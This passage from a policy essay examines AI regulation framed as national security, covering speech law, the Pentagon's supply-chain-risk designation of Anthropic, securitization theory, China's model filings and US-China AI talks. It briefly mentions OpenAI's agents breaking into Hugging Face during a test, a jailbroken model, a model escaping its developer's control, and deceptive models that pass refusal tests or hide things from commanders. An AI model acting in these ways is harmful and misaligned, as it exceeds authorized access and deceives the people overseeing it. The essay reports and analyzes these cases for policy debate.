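A government that decides who may publish or use a model may also be restricting speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward.

In the best-known precedent, from the 1990s, a mathematics graduate student named Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court held that source code is speech, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it, because the government relaxed the rules. EFF, a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

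Mark and Scher draw the narrower lesson that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write and the text people produce with a model, but not the model's weights. The 1999 opinion covered source code, which programmers read, and left out the version that only a machine can follow. Weights are closer to the machine's version, since nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. On this view, a licensing system for models could survive in court. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

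Naming an adversary does not remove these limits. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government had cited national security. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Court required licensing systems for speech to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. If using a model counts as speech, which is unsettled, Lutnick's letter would be hard to defend on both points. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it provides hearings and appeals.

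Export rules avoid part of this conflict by exempting software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could use this exemption. The exemption suits open-weight models better, because the public could use Fable 5 but not copy it. As with the August testing framework, models that any adversary can download escape the rules.

### Finding the adversary

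A company selling a model online can seldom tell which customers are spies or hackers. Officials therefore have to base restrictions on something else, such as nationality or the model's abilities, and the restrictions then cover many people who are no threat, as the June order did.

Restrictions based on abilities could spread further. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that nearly every frontier model can do something officials might call sensitive. A restriction stays narrow, and lapses as competitors catch up, if officials control only abilities that no other available model has. If they control an ability regardless of which other models have it, the restriction could cover every frontier model for as long as adversaries exist.

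Froman sees few if any constraints on how far the state may intervene in AI companies' business. He also notes an inconsistency. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for deciding some uses of its model were too dangerous, and a few months later the government decided another of the company's models was too dangerous to release.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The earlier dispute is the clearest test of whether a power aimed at adversaries stays aimed at them. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably.

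On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

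In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) described the label as one for "adversaries of the U.S. government who may sabotage its technology systems". Anthropic was the first American company to receive it and was still the only one in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

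| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did officials act? | To retaliate for the company's criticism | Because it refused a contract term they considered essential |
| Did it get fair notice? | No | Yes |
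| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin explained her reasons in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The government had relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach into its models after the military installed them. By August it had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Officials appealed instead to "trust", citing the company's hostility in the press.

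Lin called the invocation of national security "empty" and did not believe that Hegseth and his department feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and his department kept negotiating with it afterward.

The appeals court, however, sided with the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to weigh the risks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

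The two courts seem to have had different facts in mind. In Lin's account, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The two restrictions on the Pentagon's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model.

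Thayer's argument is convincing as a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important system creates a risk even if it intends no harm, because a new restriction could surface during an operation. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that officials who distrusted the company could stop doing business with it, and that Congress requires them to consider such milder measures first. That reply seems right insofar as the Pentagon wanted only to avoid relying on Claude. Hegseth's order against contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic went much further and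 is hard to explain except as punishment.

Neither ruling is final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was open in October. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban on federal agencies and contractors.

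CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Congress may narrow the meaning again through a pending defense bill, which, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), would prohibit officials from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

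The requirement that a measure target an adversary did very little to restrain officials here. They applied a label meant for saboteurs to an American company in a contract dispute, and so far one court has let them. The dispute began when the company judged that its model was not reliable enough for a task, which is the kind of judgment a safety regulator would want developers to make. Other companies have now seen that making such a judgment can lead to being labeled this way.

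Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concedes that the June export order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it. But he thinks this administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. He can imagine officials secretly requiring changes to a model's output before allowing its release. There is no evidence that they have, but the testing framework is secret, so it would be hard to find out. Thayer himself accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but under the export act it nearly has become one.

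### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offer a theory of how governments win consent for such exceptions. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as one, a process they call "securitization". A political leader, for example, declares that something of great value, such as the nation, faces an existential threat. If the audience that matters accepts this, the leader may break rules that would normally apply, for instance by acting in secret or without a vote. If it does not, the leader has made only a "securitizing move".

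Calling something securitization does not mean that the threat is false, since a leader can securitize a real missile or an imaginary plot. But Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and officials have to explain themselves.

The theory fits AI policy well in that officials who would not support a safety rule accepted testing, secrecy and a forced withdrawal once the subject was hackers and China. It fits the June order less well, because Lutnick hardly had to persuade anyone. Congress had provided the exceptional power in 2018, and he needed only to send a letter. Buzan and his co-authors allow for such cases, since they argue that where a threat persists, governments build permanent institutions around it and no longer have to make the case each time.

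Safety advocates also securitize AI when they compare it with pandemics and nuclear war, since they are asking for exceptional measures, but for the sake of humanity rather than one country. The two appeals can conflict, because a fast American lab may protect the country from a rival while endangering humanity. In his doctoral thesis on great-power rivalry (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments often fail to act on threats to humanity because concern for national security takes priority. This is a reason for safety advocates to be careful about borrowing the language of security, and it supports Leicht's warning that doing so would feed an arms race.

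In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local officials, companies and the public, and that this could hold back the technology the government wanted to promote.

Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitization can be just if the threat is real and serious, the response is proportionate, and officials end the exceptional measures once the threat has passed. The June order does poorly on the first condition because other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, and on the second because it covered nearly all of humanity. It does better on the third because Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, although he kept the power to reinstate it. A well-supported order against a model that was escaping its developer's control could meet all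 three conditions without any foreign enemy.

### China's filing requirement

Many people who argue for treating AI as a contest also assume that the rival does not restrain itself, so American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China has regulated AI for years. It adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Products must display their filing numbers. By the end of 2025, companies had filed more than 700 models.

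China's rules are stricter on paper than anything in federal American law, but they focus mainly on political content. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the 2023 rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to check, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. A deceptive model could pass that test easily. The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only in its own research.

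The premise is false as people usually state it, because China does review models before release, and its developers still came within about eight months of the American frontier. This is useful evidence against the claim that any review would cripple an industry, but weak evidence that China would slow down to prevent a loss of control. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that it is not racing at any cost, but they themselves say Beijing's aim was to create demand for Chinese chips.

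The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The filing system shows that when officials do not have to distinguish the two, a review that began with dangers to the public can become a way to control what people read. Carvao thinks the American system needs narrow limits for this reason, along with clear standards and rights of appeal.

### The adversary as a partner

In 2026 the American government also began cooperating with its main rival on AI. After a summit in September, it announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called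 for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

An incident channel makes the most sense for accidents. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably suspect the American government. An explanation within hours could prevent retaliation. The American and Soviet navies made an agreement for similar reasons in 1972, after several near collisions at sea. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions to benefit from it.

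But Washington can explain an incident only if it knows about it. OpenAI learned of the July break-in days after its victim did, and had no federal duty to report it. A working channel to Beijing would therefore depend on American labs monitoring their models and telling the government promptly when something went wrong. In this case, an official who cared only about security, and not about alignment, would have a good reason to want a domestic safety rule.

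The promise of human control is less useful against misalignment, because a commander can approve every strike and still depend on a model that has hidden something from him. An unwritten agreement between two presidents also may not outlast either of them. Still, the talks undercut the claim that security officials can deal with a danger only if an enemy is behind it.

### How purpose shapes an institution

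The official purpose of a measure may matter little at first but a great deal ten years later, because it influences whom an agency hires. Export officials know about countries, front companies and military uses, but their agencies have had no reason to hire people who can read a training log. Britain's AISI already had alignment researchers when it became a security institute, and it kept them. An agency that starts with security staff would have to notice that it lacked such researchers, then persuade its superiors to pay for them.

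An agency's purpose also influences what it measures. An office responsible for staying ahead of China will count the months by which American models lead, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, and will see a delay for testing as a loss. One responsible for preventing accidents would instead count accidents and near misses. The same officials could track both, but they would need to know which mattered more when a test result put the lead at risk.

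In theory, a security measure should end when the threat does, but rivalries between great powers seldom have a clear end. When the previous export control law expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, which kept the controls in force until Congress passed the 2018 act. Safety rules can also outlive their usefulness, but the developer of a safe model could at least ask a regulator to release it from them, whereas no American company can end the rivalry with China.

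Rules aimed at adversaries can also cover accidents. The federal rules on dangerous pathogens come largely from fear of terrorism, and Congress strengthened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI checks people who want to work with listed germs and toxins. But laboratories must also have biosafety plans and report accidental releases, so inspectors look for carelessness as well as disloyalty. The program shares some faults with the AI measures. For example, its list can omit a dangerous organism that nobody thought to include. But it does require laboratories to prevent and report accidents, and neither Lutnick's letters nor section 3 of Executive Order 14409 contains a similar requirement for AI.
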